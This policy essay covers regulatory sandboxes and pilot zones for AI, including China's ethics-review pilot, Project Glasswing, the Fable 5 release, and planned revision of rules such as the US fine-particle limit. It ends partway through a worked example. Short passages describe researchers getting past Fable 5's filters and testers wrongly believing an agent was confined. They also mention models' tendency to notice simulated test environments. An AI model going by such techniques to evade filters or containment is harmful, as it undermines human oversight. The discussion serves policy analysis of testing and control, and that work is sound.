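China's first national rules on AI ethics review took effect in March 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). The rules require organisations that develop AI to set up internal ethics committees. Certain high-risk projects may also need review by outside experts. These include systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in settings where a failure could endanger people.

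The committees consider human well-being, fairness, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that they also look at how developers selected their training data. Their remit is partly political. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of an earlier draft, says that committees had to confirm that a technology would neither endanger lives nor undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A favourable review therefore covers some of what people elsewhere mean by AI safety, and some things they would not count as safety.

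On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot of these reviews, to run from 1 June to 30 November. It covers provinces that contain one of the ministry's own AI zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gives the fullest account in English in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Each province had to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan by 20 May, only 11 days after the announcement. The cities were to set up review centres for organisations without their own committee, and each province was to hold at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects.

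The national rules already applied when the pilot began, so the pilot could show how to run reviews but could not help the government decide whether to require them. The ministry wants the expert reviews to inform changes to the national list of high-risk activities, and cities to help turn methods that work into more than five technical standards. It also planned a shared database of cases in which AI had raised ethical risks. Zeng Tieyong, an academic interviewed in China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026), sees the aim as developing methods that the whole country can copy.

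A province that holds three expert reviews could easily miss a flaw in the procedure. If the flaw shows up in one review in five, the province has only a 49% chance of seeing it even once. If ten provinces pooled their 30 reviews, the flaw would almost certainly appear, so the shared database may be more valuable than any one city's report.

The ministry checks progress every month and evaluates a final report from each city. Regions that perform well receive public recognition, funding and favourable policies. These rewards may encourage cities to take the work seriously, but they also give cities a reason to choose easy cases and leave embarrassing ones out of their reports.

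### How local driving rules spread

Self-driving cars offer a longer record of local rules informing national ones. Around the start of 2018, Beijing issued rules for testing automated cars on its roads, covering liability for accidents. Shanghai soon followed with additional safety requirements. Three national ministries set common rules for road tests in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues credit the local trials with informing national policy, though they describe the first local and national rules as running in parallel. The ministries could have borrowed the cities' wording that year, but they had little time to learn from the trials' results.

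The later rules are better evidence of local influence. In 2021 the national rules expanded beyond road tests to include demonstrations that carried passengers and freight. Shenzhen then adopted China's first comprehensive legislation on automated vehicles, and national schemes followed for allowing such vehicles onto the market and into transport services. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two car models that can drive themselves under limited conditions, on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Xu (2026), in *Experimentalist Governance*, reports that China now has 17 national test zones for automated driving and says that local practice provided experience for national legislation.

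Some of that experience was legal. Several local governments had to decide who is responsible for an accident that happens while the system has control, which national lawmakers would also have to decide. They can learn a good deal from even one city that has a real dispute to settle, even if its roads are unusual.

Local trials, like small sandbox tests, are poor at measuring rare dangers. Test cars in Hangzhou have driven nearly 2.5 million kilometres, according to Xu. If a fault caused one serious crash every 10 million kilometres on average, there would be only about a 22% chance of seeing such a crash over that distance.

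### Trial sites are richer and try harder

Wang and Yang's study is the best evidence on how far Chinese trials can predict the effect of a national policy. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. For each trial, they compared the places that took part with those that did not, by economic output per person in the year before the trial. Where a province had selected the counties, they compared counties only within that province.

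The trial sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the trials. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of all trials. Carbon trading, for example, began in seven of the most developed places in China and then became national policy.

Trials that involved several ministries were slightly less skewed towards rich places than simpler trials. Needing capable officials to carry out a complicated policy would be a good reason to start in rich places, but it doesn't seem to explain this pattern. China's main planning agency had also said that trial sites should be "fairly representative".

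Wang and Yang estimate that political factors, including officials' career incentives and personal connections, account for nearly half of the skew towards richer places. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, while those in failed trials had no such advantage. Leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more trials. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more trials to provinces where their minister had once worked.

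Local governments also put unusual effort into the trials, spending about 5% more on the relevant part of their budgets than they otherwise would have. When a policy went national, places that had not taken part in the trial did not increase their spending in the same way.

The central government only partly allowed for all this when it judged the results. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land, unrelated to the policy on trial. When this doubled a county's land income, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, apparently because the government credited the policy with some of the effects of the extra income.

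In the 2021 working paper, the effect of a policy on local economic growth was 74% smaller overall when it spread beyond the trial sites. A policy that added one percentage point to growth in the trial would add only about a quarter of a point elsewhere. The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), reports the same three problems, with site selection, local effort and the government's reading of the results.

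The 74% figure is about economic growth, so we can't use it to estimate how much weaker an AI safety rule would become outside its trial cities. But the same biases could easily affect the ethics-review pilot, because it runs in provinces that already have substantial AI industries, the provinces nominate their own cities, and the ministry rewards good performance.

The size of the error would depend on the share of AI projects in the trial cities. Suppose reviews catch 80% of risky projects there but only 40% elsewhere, where experts are scarcer. A national scheme would catch 48% if the trial cities host a fifth of all projects, and 72%, fairly close to the trial result, if they host four-fifths. Unrepresentative sites are therefore a smaller problem for rules on developing AI, which happens in relatively few cities, than for rules on using it in every hospital and school.

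### Finding faults without predicting national effects

A trial can still expose practical faults even if it gives a poor estimate of what a policy would do nationally. Wang and Yang accept that trials can prevent policy disasters. Their study does not compare China's record with what would have happened without trials. About 46% of the trials did not lead to a national policy, although the central government had initially considered the policies promising. This suggests the trials screened out some bad ideas, though we cannot tell how many of the rejected policies were bad.

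Failure in a favourable place is also more informative than success there. If a rich city with extra money and an ambitious mayor cannot find enough qualified people to review AI projects, a poorer city will probably struggle too. The ministry would learn little about the poorer city from the rich one's success.

Some faults in a policy appear only in places that a ministry would not normally choose first. One trial let provinces bypass city governments and deal directly with counties. The first counties were mostly richer ones, and richer counties benefited, so the policy would have looked like a success if the trial had stopped after the first round. Later rounds included poorer counties, whose economies did worse after the change. Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had no net effect, with gains in some counties and losses in others. The government ended the trial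 in 2015 without extending the policy nationwide.

AI trials could miss problems in a similar way. Xu warns that a trial limited to leading companies or a single setting may overlook small firms and vulnerable groups, and that participants may alter data or report only the parts that suit them. Results can also go out of date as the technology changes.

The industry ministry could reduce these problems fairly cheaply by assigning a few ordinary cities to its next trial. In Wang and Yang's data, sites that the central government assigned were closer to representative than those chosen partly through volunteering. The ministry could also record the extra money and staff each city used, and publish its reasons when it drops a policy so other governments can learn from the failure.

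It would also help if cities tried different versions of a rule. Luo and colleagues found that after 2013 local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. If ten cities run ethics reviews from the same template, the ministry learns how that template works in ten places, but not whether another would work better. Copying can also spread mistakes. Luo and colleagues describe central orders that put wind farms in provinces with little wind. A trial in one of those provinces would probably have exposed the problem.

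## Whether a frontier model can be tested inside a sandbox or a pilot zone

Sandboxes and pilot zones have mostly covered products with a known purpose and place of use, such as a payment app or a self-driving car. A frontier model has neither, because the same model can answer a nurse's question, write accounting software and look for security holes in a power station, all in different countries. Whether a regulator can test one this way before general release depends on who uses it, what it can access and how the developer distributes it.

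### Four conditions for a supervised trial

A supervised trial should meet four conditions:

1. Its effects stay within a boundary, such as a list of customers or a set of roads.
2. Someone can stop it, and can undo or make good any harm.
3. Its results carry over to ordinary use.
4. The firm has a reason to join.

A trial without a boundary is the same as a release. People inside the boundary can learn about the risk and complain to a known supervisor, who can count what goes wrong. People outside it have not agreed to the trial, and the supervisor may never record harm to them.

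Stopping a trial does not undo its effects. A firm can quickly switch off a faulty payment app, but its customers still need their money back. The FCA therefore made some sandbox firms guarantee their customers' transfers.

The regulator will use a trial to make decisions about users and settings that were not part of it, so even a trial that goes perfectly can mislead if its results don't carry over to them. Most sandboxes are also voluntary, so a scheme that offers firms nothing will attract few of them, probably those with the least to hide. A law could make joining compulsory, but firms might then be less open with the supervisor.

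It can be hard to meet all four at once. A tighter boundary protects more people but usually makes the trial less like ordinary use.

### Four trials that a regulator might supervise

The table applies the conditions to four possible trials and to an arrangement Anthropic has already tried, in which a developer gives a model to selected organisations first.

| What is on trial | Stays within a boundary | Can be stopped and undone | Results carry over | Reason to join |
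|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant built on a frontier model | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, if the model stays the same | Strong where the product needs approval |
| Agent with internet access | Only with a list of approved sites | Easy to stop, often hard to undo | Less with tighter limits | Varies |
| Model with published weights | No | No | Only in part, from tests before publication | Weak |
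| Model used only inside its developer | Partly | Easy to stop, hard to undo | Yes, for internal use | Weak without a legal duty |
| Model given first to selected organisations | Yes for access, less so for effects | Easy to stop, partly undone | In part | Fairly strong |

Suppose a hospital tries out an AI assistant on two wards. The assistant drafts discharge letters and suggests follow-up treatment, and a doctor checks every draft. The trial has a clear boundary, and if the drafts are bad, the doctors can go back to writing their own. But some harm to patients would be permanent. The Regulatory Review notes that in health care, individuals bear the stakes of a failed test, so the trial needs the doctor's check and a way to compensate patients. The supplier has a good reason to join because software that guides treatment usually needs approval as a medical device, and the trial would produce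 evidence for that approval.

The main weakness is that the developer may replace the underlying model within months. If the supplier switches models after the assistant passes the trial, the results apply to a product no longer in use. The trial plan could keep the model version fixed and require a shorter repeat trial after any change. With that addition, the assistant would also suit a pilot zone, such as all the hospitals in one city.

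An agent with internet access is much harder to confine than a self-driving car. A city can keep the cars on its own streets, but an agent running in Shenzhen can fill in a form in Philadelphia. The 2026 incidents showed that testers can believe an agent is confined when it isn't. A supervisor can stop the agent at once but can't take back emails it has already sent.

A workable trial might limit a flight-booking agent to the websites of three airlines that have agreed to cancel mistaken bookings. Most errors would then be reversible, but the regulator would learn little about how the agent behaves on sites that have not prepared for it. A simulated internet has the same drawback, and models' tendency to notice or assume that they are in a simulation makes it worse. A firm might want the record of a supervised trial to show cautious customers, such as banks, but it has less reason to wait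 for one if it can already legally sell its agent to everyone else.

Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, once they are published. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on, without any of the developer's filters or monitoring. If 1,000 people downloaded the weights and each had an independent 99% chance of deleting them at the developer's request, about ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none would survive is about 1 in 23,000.

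Any trial of an open-weight model has to come before its weights are published. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers, where it can limit access and switch the model off. This would expose ordinary faults but not what people will do once they can retrain the model, so testers have to retrain it themselves, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Publishing the weights has benefits, such as letting researchers examine the model without the developer's permission. A trial would only delay those benefits, but a developer that is already free to publish gains little by waiting.

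Restricting a model to a company's employees may not fully contain its effects, because the model may help to write security software or train a later model, and any faults it introduces can leave the company in those products. The company can turn the model off quickly, but finding everything it contributed over several months could take far longer. Results from an internal trial apply unusually well to ordinary internal use, because the model does the same work in both.

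The main obstacle is that companies lack a reason to join a sandbox. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes (2025) explain in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* that the EU's Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. A company whose internal work is excluded in this way has nothing to gain from a European sandbox. Outsiders currently get access to such work by contract, as METR has at Anthropic.

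### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

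The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

The list of participants clearly limited who had access to the model, but the findings were harder to contain. Although Anthropic could end a partner's access at any time, the partner would still know about any flaws it had learned of. A flaw in a widely used program endangers everyone who runs it until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Both sides had good reasons to take part, since the partners got a powerful tool and Anthropic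 could learn from its use before a wider release.

It is harder to say how much anyone learned about the model itself. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

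*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. This is good evidence of a jump in one dangerous ability.

The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on searching for flaws had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

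Higher spending can make a new model seem like a bigger improvement than it is. Suppose a partner used to spend $10,000 on an older model and find 20 flaws, and now spends $40,000 on the new one and finds 100. The partner finds five times as many flaws, but only a quarter more per dollar. Project Glasswing was an effort to fix software quickly and had no such comparison built in.

### The wider release in June

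On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that passed requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks.

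Anthropic could learn little from Project Glasswing about whether Fable 5 was safe to release, because the project's participants were vetted defenders and the model's safety depended on filters that had to stop misuse by people Anthropic had not vetted. Anthropic had outside testers attack those filters before launch. They found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour), though the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

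Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because of a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new filter blocks the technique over 99% of the time. Public access returned on 1 July. The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a model quickly if it has kept control of the weights.

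### What a regulator would have added

In a sandbox, a regulator would have agreed with Anthropic in advance on the conditions for a wider release. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" filters strong enough to make abilities like those of Mythos generally available. A week later it released Fable 5 and described its filters as robust enough. The filters may already have been better than the 2 June statement suggested, but outsiders had no agreed standard for checking them. A sandbox plan written in April could have specified which attacks the filters had to withstand and who would test them.

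The regulator could also have asked some partners to run an older model on the same code with the same budget. That would have largely answered Epoch AI's question about finding flaws, at little extra cost.

A better procedure for suspending access might have mattered most. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The order also cut off Mythos 5, the version meant for defenders, until officials approved its return to some American organisations on 26 June. A supervisor who already had the test records might have accepted a repair to the filter instead. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that the government overreacted, but it also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process.

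Finally, a regulator would have published criteria for choosing participants and set an end date. Early access to the strongest model is a commercial advantage, and Anthropic decided who got it. In October it moved the partners into a three-tier access scheme, so the trial gradually became an ordinary service. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work.

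Applying to a sandbox first would have delayed Project Glasswing, which went from announcement to general release in nine weeks. An EU authority may take three months to answer a sandbox application, and serious flaws would have stayed unfixed while officials reviewed it.

### Large developers with few rules to escape

Sandboxes were designed for companies unlike frontier developers. The typical firm in the FCA's scheme was small and needed permission to sell its product, whereas a frontier developer has plenty of lawyers and, in most places, needs no licence to release a model. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes doubt that protection from fines means much even in the EU, because most of the AI Act's duties begin when a product reaches the market, after the sandbox stage. In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval,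 according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

This is a strong objection to offering frontier developers exemptions, but a weaker one to supervised testing, which several developers have accepted without an exemption. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on models with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

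The June order adds a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Three agencies use classified tests to set the threshold, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for the possibility of up to 30 days of government access before release. In Europe, Spain opened its sandbox pilot to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

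Developers would probably join such a scheme mainly to avoid sudden restrictions. Two weeks after the order against Fable 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI complied but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI and Fable 5's developer both asked for a more predictable process. A scheme that firms join because the alternative is a sudden ban is voluntary only in a loose sense.

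The American scheme also spreads lessons poorly. The White House planned to show its testing framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Keeping test questions secret makes sense, as the coaching for China's official exam shows, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, which is odd because their models can't be withdrawn once released.

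### Staff, access and secure computing

Supervising a frontier model takes people who can run it, attack its filters and interpret the results. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, warn that European authorities may lack the staff and expertise even for the sandboxes the AI Act already requires. Anthropic has promised to provide engineers and computing power for government tests. This would ease the shortage but make the testers more dependent on the company they are testing.

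Testers also need some distance from politicians, because a government that wants a launch to go ahead, or wants to punish a company, could pressure them. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Testers should have access to the model with its filters, to see what the public would get, and without them, to see what an attacker might unlock. If the trial includes a limited release, they also need the usage records. Thirty days may be enough to measure hacking ability, but it is short for observing how people use a model. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic mainly on one question about the speed of AI research.

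Testers who use the developer's servers may reveal their questions to the developer, while those who use their own need a great deal of computing power and must protect an unreleased model from theft. Longo and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Factories, which combine supercomputers and data centres, could host sandboxes. Such a site would also need strict control of internet access, as the UK institute's incident showed.

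### Trials of applications and trials of models

Most of these difficulties are smaller when the trial covers one application. The hospital assistant has a stated purpose, known users and a supplier that wants approval. It also fits the draft EU rules, which admit only systems not yet on the market, because an application can be new even when the model inside it has been on sale for months.

The underlying model has no such list of uses, so good results in ten hospitals would provide almost no evidence of whether it could help someone attack a bank. The same limit would apply to the planned EU-level sandbox. If a developer entered a chatbot, the AI Office would see how the model behaves with that product's filters and customers, but not what it can do without them. Finding that out requires separate tests of dangerous abilities in a closed environment before release.

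A limited release like Project Glasswing falls in between. As long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can restrict access and end the trial, and a regulator could learn a good deal from the usage records. But the developer excludes the people most likely to misuse the model, so even a well-run trial will provide little evidence of what they would do after a general release.

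## Rules written to be revised

A supervised trial is of little use to the public if nobody can change the rules afterwards. A law requiring hacking tests with live internet access would have stayed in force after the UK AI Security Institute stopped using that method. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by planning for revision when they first write a rule.

### Four ways to plan for revision

Planned adaptation means adopting a rule with a commitment to review it and a programme to gather evidence for that review. A law on hacking tests might require a regulator to review the test method every two years and fund research into what it misses.

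A sunset clause sets a date on which a rule expires unless the legislature renews it. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, gives the example of American tax breaks for wind and solar power, whose sunset clauses have made Congress reconsider them periodically. A sunset clause forces a decision but does not fund research, so legislators may know no more about the rule when it expires than when they passed it.

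The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has written at length about experimental legislation, which is temporary and covers only some people or places, so that the government can compare results before deciding on a general law. For example, the hacking test might apply to half of all developers for two years. Reeve Bull's essay *Regulatory Trial and Error*, in The Regulatory Review, describes assigning firms at random as the most ambitious version. Random assignment would give the clearest comparison, but Bull accepts that treating similar firms differently purely by chance raises questions of fairness and equal protection.

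Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin use the term "experimentalist governance" for an arrangement in which many authorities agree on a broad goal and each chooses its own way of pursuing it. The authorities report and compare their results, then revise their methods and sometimes the goal. For example, each EU country could test models for hacking ability in its own way and exchange results with the others every year.

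| Approach | What triggers revision | Who gathers evidence | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned adaptation | A review date, or an event such as an accident | A body with the duty and the money to do it | The old rule stays in force |
| Sunset clause | The expiry date | Nobody, unless the law names someone | The rule lapses |
| Experimental legislation | The end of the trial | An evaluator, usually named in the law | The trial ends and the ordinary rule returns |
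| Experimentalist governance | Differences between the authorities' results | The authorities themselves | Each authority keeps its own method |

The effect of political deadlock may matter most in choosing between a sunset clause and planned adaptation for a safety rule. Deadlock ends a rule that has a sunset clause, so its opponents only have to block the renewal. Under planned adaptation, the rule stays in place during a deadlock, even if it is outdated. A legislature that fears a gap in protection more than an outdated requirement should therefore prefer a review date to an expiry date.

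### The survey of 32 American programmes

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told US agencies to re-examine their old rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) tried to find out how often agencies did so. They compiled 32 initiatives: eleven from a summary of the agencies' reports on Bush's 90-day review of 1992, twelve suggested by lawyers, officials and others, and nine government-wide initiatives they added themselves.

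They first checked whether each initiative had taken place and had involved substantive changes to existing rules. More than half failed this check. Six were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried them out. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration had asked the public for its "worst three" rules, as it had planned. Some of these reviews may have taken place without leaving a record, but the public could not have learned much from them.

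The remaining initiatives had to meet two conditions. The agency must have committed in advance to re-evaluating the policy from scratch, and someone must have tried systematically to gather new facts for that purpose. A few initiatives did not qualify because the agency changed or abolished rules without trying to find out their effects, which McCray and colleagues call "changing without learning".

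Several others were cases of "learning without changing". The federal road safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule that the agency had adjusted as a result. A developer that tests its models well but ignores the findings would be in a similar position.

Five programmes passed, covering air pollution limits, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The share of ordinary American rules that adapt in this way is probably lower than the one in six found in this sample, because the researchers looked for programmes with a reputation for reviewing rules.

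All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. They argue that a scheduled review creates demand for research, since few people will pay to study a question that the government treats as closed. Scheduled reviews also need funding. Scientists used to update the human nutrition standards about every five years, but core funding ended in 1995 and reviews now happen only when several sponsors agree to pay.

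### The American limit on fine particles

Particulate matter is soot, dust and other fine material in the air. Breathing it can aggravate asthma and contribute to heart attacks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on it under the Clean Air Act, which the states must meet. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules accounted for about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and that controlling particulate matter accounted for 90% of that share. Controlling this one kind of pollution would therefore account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits, although the estimates are very uncertain.

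Congress added a five-year review of pollutant limits to the Clean Air Act in 1977, late in working out a compromise between the House and the Senate. In each review, EPA's scientists summarise the research on a pollutant. An independent group, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks their summary and recommends any changes to the limit. The head of EPA then decides, and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

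Congress also gave EPA more money for particulate research than the agency had requested. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, helped direct a ten-year research programme at the largest gaps in knowledge before the coming reviews.

The reviews changed what EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. The first standard, in 1971, covered the total amount of suspended dust and smoke. Studies then linked health damage more closely to small particles, so in 1987 EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across. In 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres. It set the annual limit for these at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air and lowered it to 12 in 2013. If the rules had let officials adjust only the original number, they could have tightened the limit on total dust and smoke but couldn't have set separate limits for the more harmful small particles.

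The timetable worked much less well. EPA completed particulate reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2013 and 2020, an average of one every eight years since the first deadline in 1980. Several reviews of air standards began only after someone sued and a court ordered EPA to proceed. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for the science. But the deadline was useful even when EPA missed it, because outsiders could enforce it in court, which they usually can't do with an agency's own promise to review its rules.

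### The fight over the 2024 limit

In December 2020, EPA kept the limit at 12. The committee had split. Some members thought the evidence of harm at low concentrations was too uncertain, while others pointed to studies that found harm in places already below the limit. EPA's head sided with the first group, noting that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5, above the limit.

The Biden administration reopened the question six months later. EPA added newer studies to its 2019 summary, and this time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. EPA chose 9 in 2024.

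Both the evidence and the committee had changed between the two decisions. EPA's new leadership dismissed all the committee's members in 2021 and appointed a new panel. The second Trump administration has since chosen its own members, and EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) describes this as "reconstituting" the committee. The committee is separate from the officials who write the rule, but the EPA administrator, whom it advises, appoints its members.

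Industry groups and 25 states challenged the new limit in court. EPA defended it at first, but changed sides after the 2024 election and asked the court in November 2025 to strike it down. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as an attempt to avoid the full public procedure for changing a rule. If the attempt had worked, the limit would have gone back to 12 without a new review of the science.

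The D.C. Circuit refused in June 2026. Its ruling, *Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), upholds the limit of 9 and settles how EPA may revise a standard early. EPA must carry out a "thorough review" of all the evidence every five years, but between those reviews it can act on the most relevant new studies alone. The judges reasoned that requiring a full review for each early revision would stop EPA from responding promptly to new science.

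The new limit has yet to take full effect. EPA missed an early 2026 deadline to identify the areas that exceed it, and health and environmental groups sued. The Center for Biological Diversity's press release *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that a second court has given EPA until 6 February 2027, three years after it announced the stricter limit, to identify them. States with areas over the limit must then write plans to clean them up.

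The limit could still be overturned. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court on 28 August to review the June ruling (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*), and the states have also filed a petition.

### Whether constant revision makes law unpredictable

The states' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, from Kentucky's Attorney General, raises the serious objection that revising a rule early without a thorough review gives too much weight to "changing policy views". Early revision can loosen rules as well as tighten them. After the ruling, a lawyer at the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the present EPA, too, may now reopen the limit with a shorter review.

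American fuel-economy standards are perhaps a better example for the objectors. In 2012 the government set targets for cars up to 2025 and scheduled a review of the later years. The EPA finished its part early, a week before Donald Trump first took office in January 2017, and kept the targets. The new administration reversed that decision in 2018 and loosened the standards in 2020, and the Biden administration tightened them again in 2021. Carmakers plan new models years in advance, so they had good reason to complain about the changes.

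*Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, raises similar doubts about AI. It describes the EU's AI Act as a continuing experiment, and therefore a less stable legal environment than it seems. The amendment that postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems appeared nine days before they were due to take effect. A company that had spent money to be ready on time did worse than one that had gambled on a delay, and if this happens often, firms will learn to wait.

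Frequent revision may also favour whoever can afford to lobby every time. Suppose taking part in a review costs $200,000 in lawyers and studies, and a consumer group can spend $1 million on reviews over 20 years. The group can afford five. If reviews come every five years, it can attend all four, but if they come every year, it will miss 15 of the 20. A large company with millions at stake will attend them all. McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups avoid reopening old rules for this reason.

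However, large firms don't seem to want constant revision either. Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the survey, told the IRGC conference that established firms prefer existing rules because they have already succeeded under them. Permanent rules also encourage lobbying, since a company that shapes a rule at the start keeps the benefit for decades. Permanent rules can also become outdated. Another speaker, Granger Morgan, described how regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because nobody fully understood casting. Engineers understand it well now, but the requirement remains.

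### Making revision more predictable

With fixed review dates, firms know when a rule may change and can plan around it. But important evidence can arrive at any time. If reviews were five years apart, the average delay before the next one would be two and a half years, even if the agency were never late, which is a long time for rules on frontier models. A power to revise early shortens the delay but makes the dates less reliable. A legislature could limit that power to specified events, such as a serious accident or the failure of a required test.

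Published criteria can make a review's outcome more predictable, as well as its date. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) proposes that an agency publish, along with each rule, what it will measure, which value judgments the rule depends on and when it will review the results. For particulate matter, EPA could have explained in 2013 how it would treat studies that found harm below the limit. Later EPA heads could still have disagreed, but they would have had to justify departing from a stated test. The proposal's review points are not binding, so an agency could follow it fully and still not revise a rule in light of what it learned.

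Criteria can also go out of date. The fuel-economy targets were based partly on how much drivers would save at the high oil prices of 2012, but by 2016 oil was much cheaper. A review limited to engineering questions would have missed this change.

The third reply is to keep the legal duty fixed and change only the technical details. Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has required limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", while regulators have changed both the size of the particles covered and the amount permitted several times. An AI law could require developers to test for dangerous abilities and let a regulator set and update the test methods, much as officials reconsider the definition of a frontier model in California's law every year.

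This helps less when the detail accounts for most of the cost. Moving from 12 to 9 changed only one number, but the states call the expense "crushing". They have a point, because a factory or power station built to meet one limit may have to operate for decades. A frontier developer replaces its models far more often and has to test each new one anyway, so a new test method every year or two should be much less disruptive.

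## How much to test before release and how much to learn afterwards

A regulator that can revise its rules still has to decide how much evidence to demand before a product goes on sale and how much to gather once people are using it. Testing before release costs money and delays the benefits of good products, but without it, bad products do harm until somebody takes them off the market or ends access to them. Economists have worked out the best mix of testing before release and learning afterwards for risky products in general, but several of their assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

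### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new product has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. A good product is worth +1 a year to society, and a bad one −20. Everybody learns which it is after one year of use, and the product would stay on sale for three years. Without a test, the expected value of a year on the market is (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 20) = −1.1.

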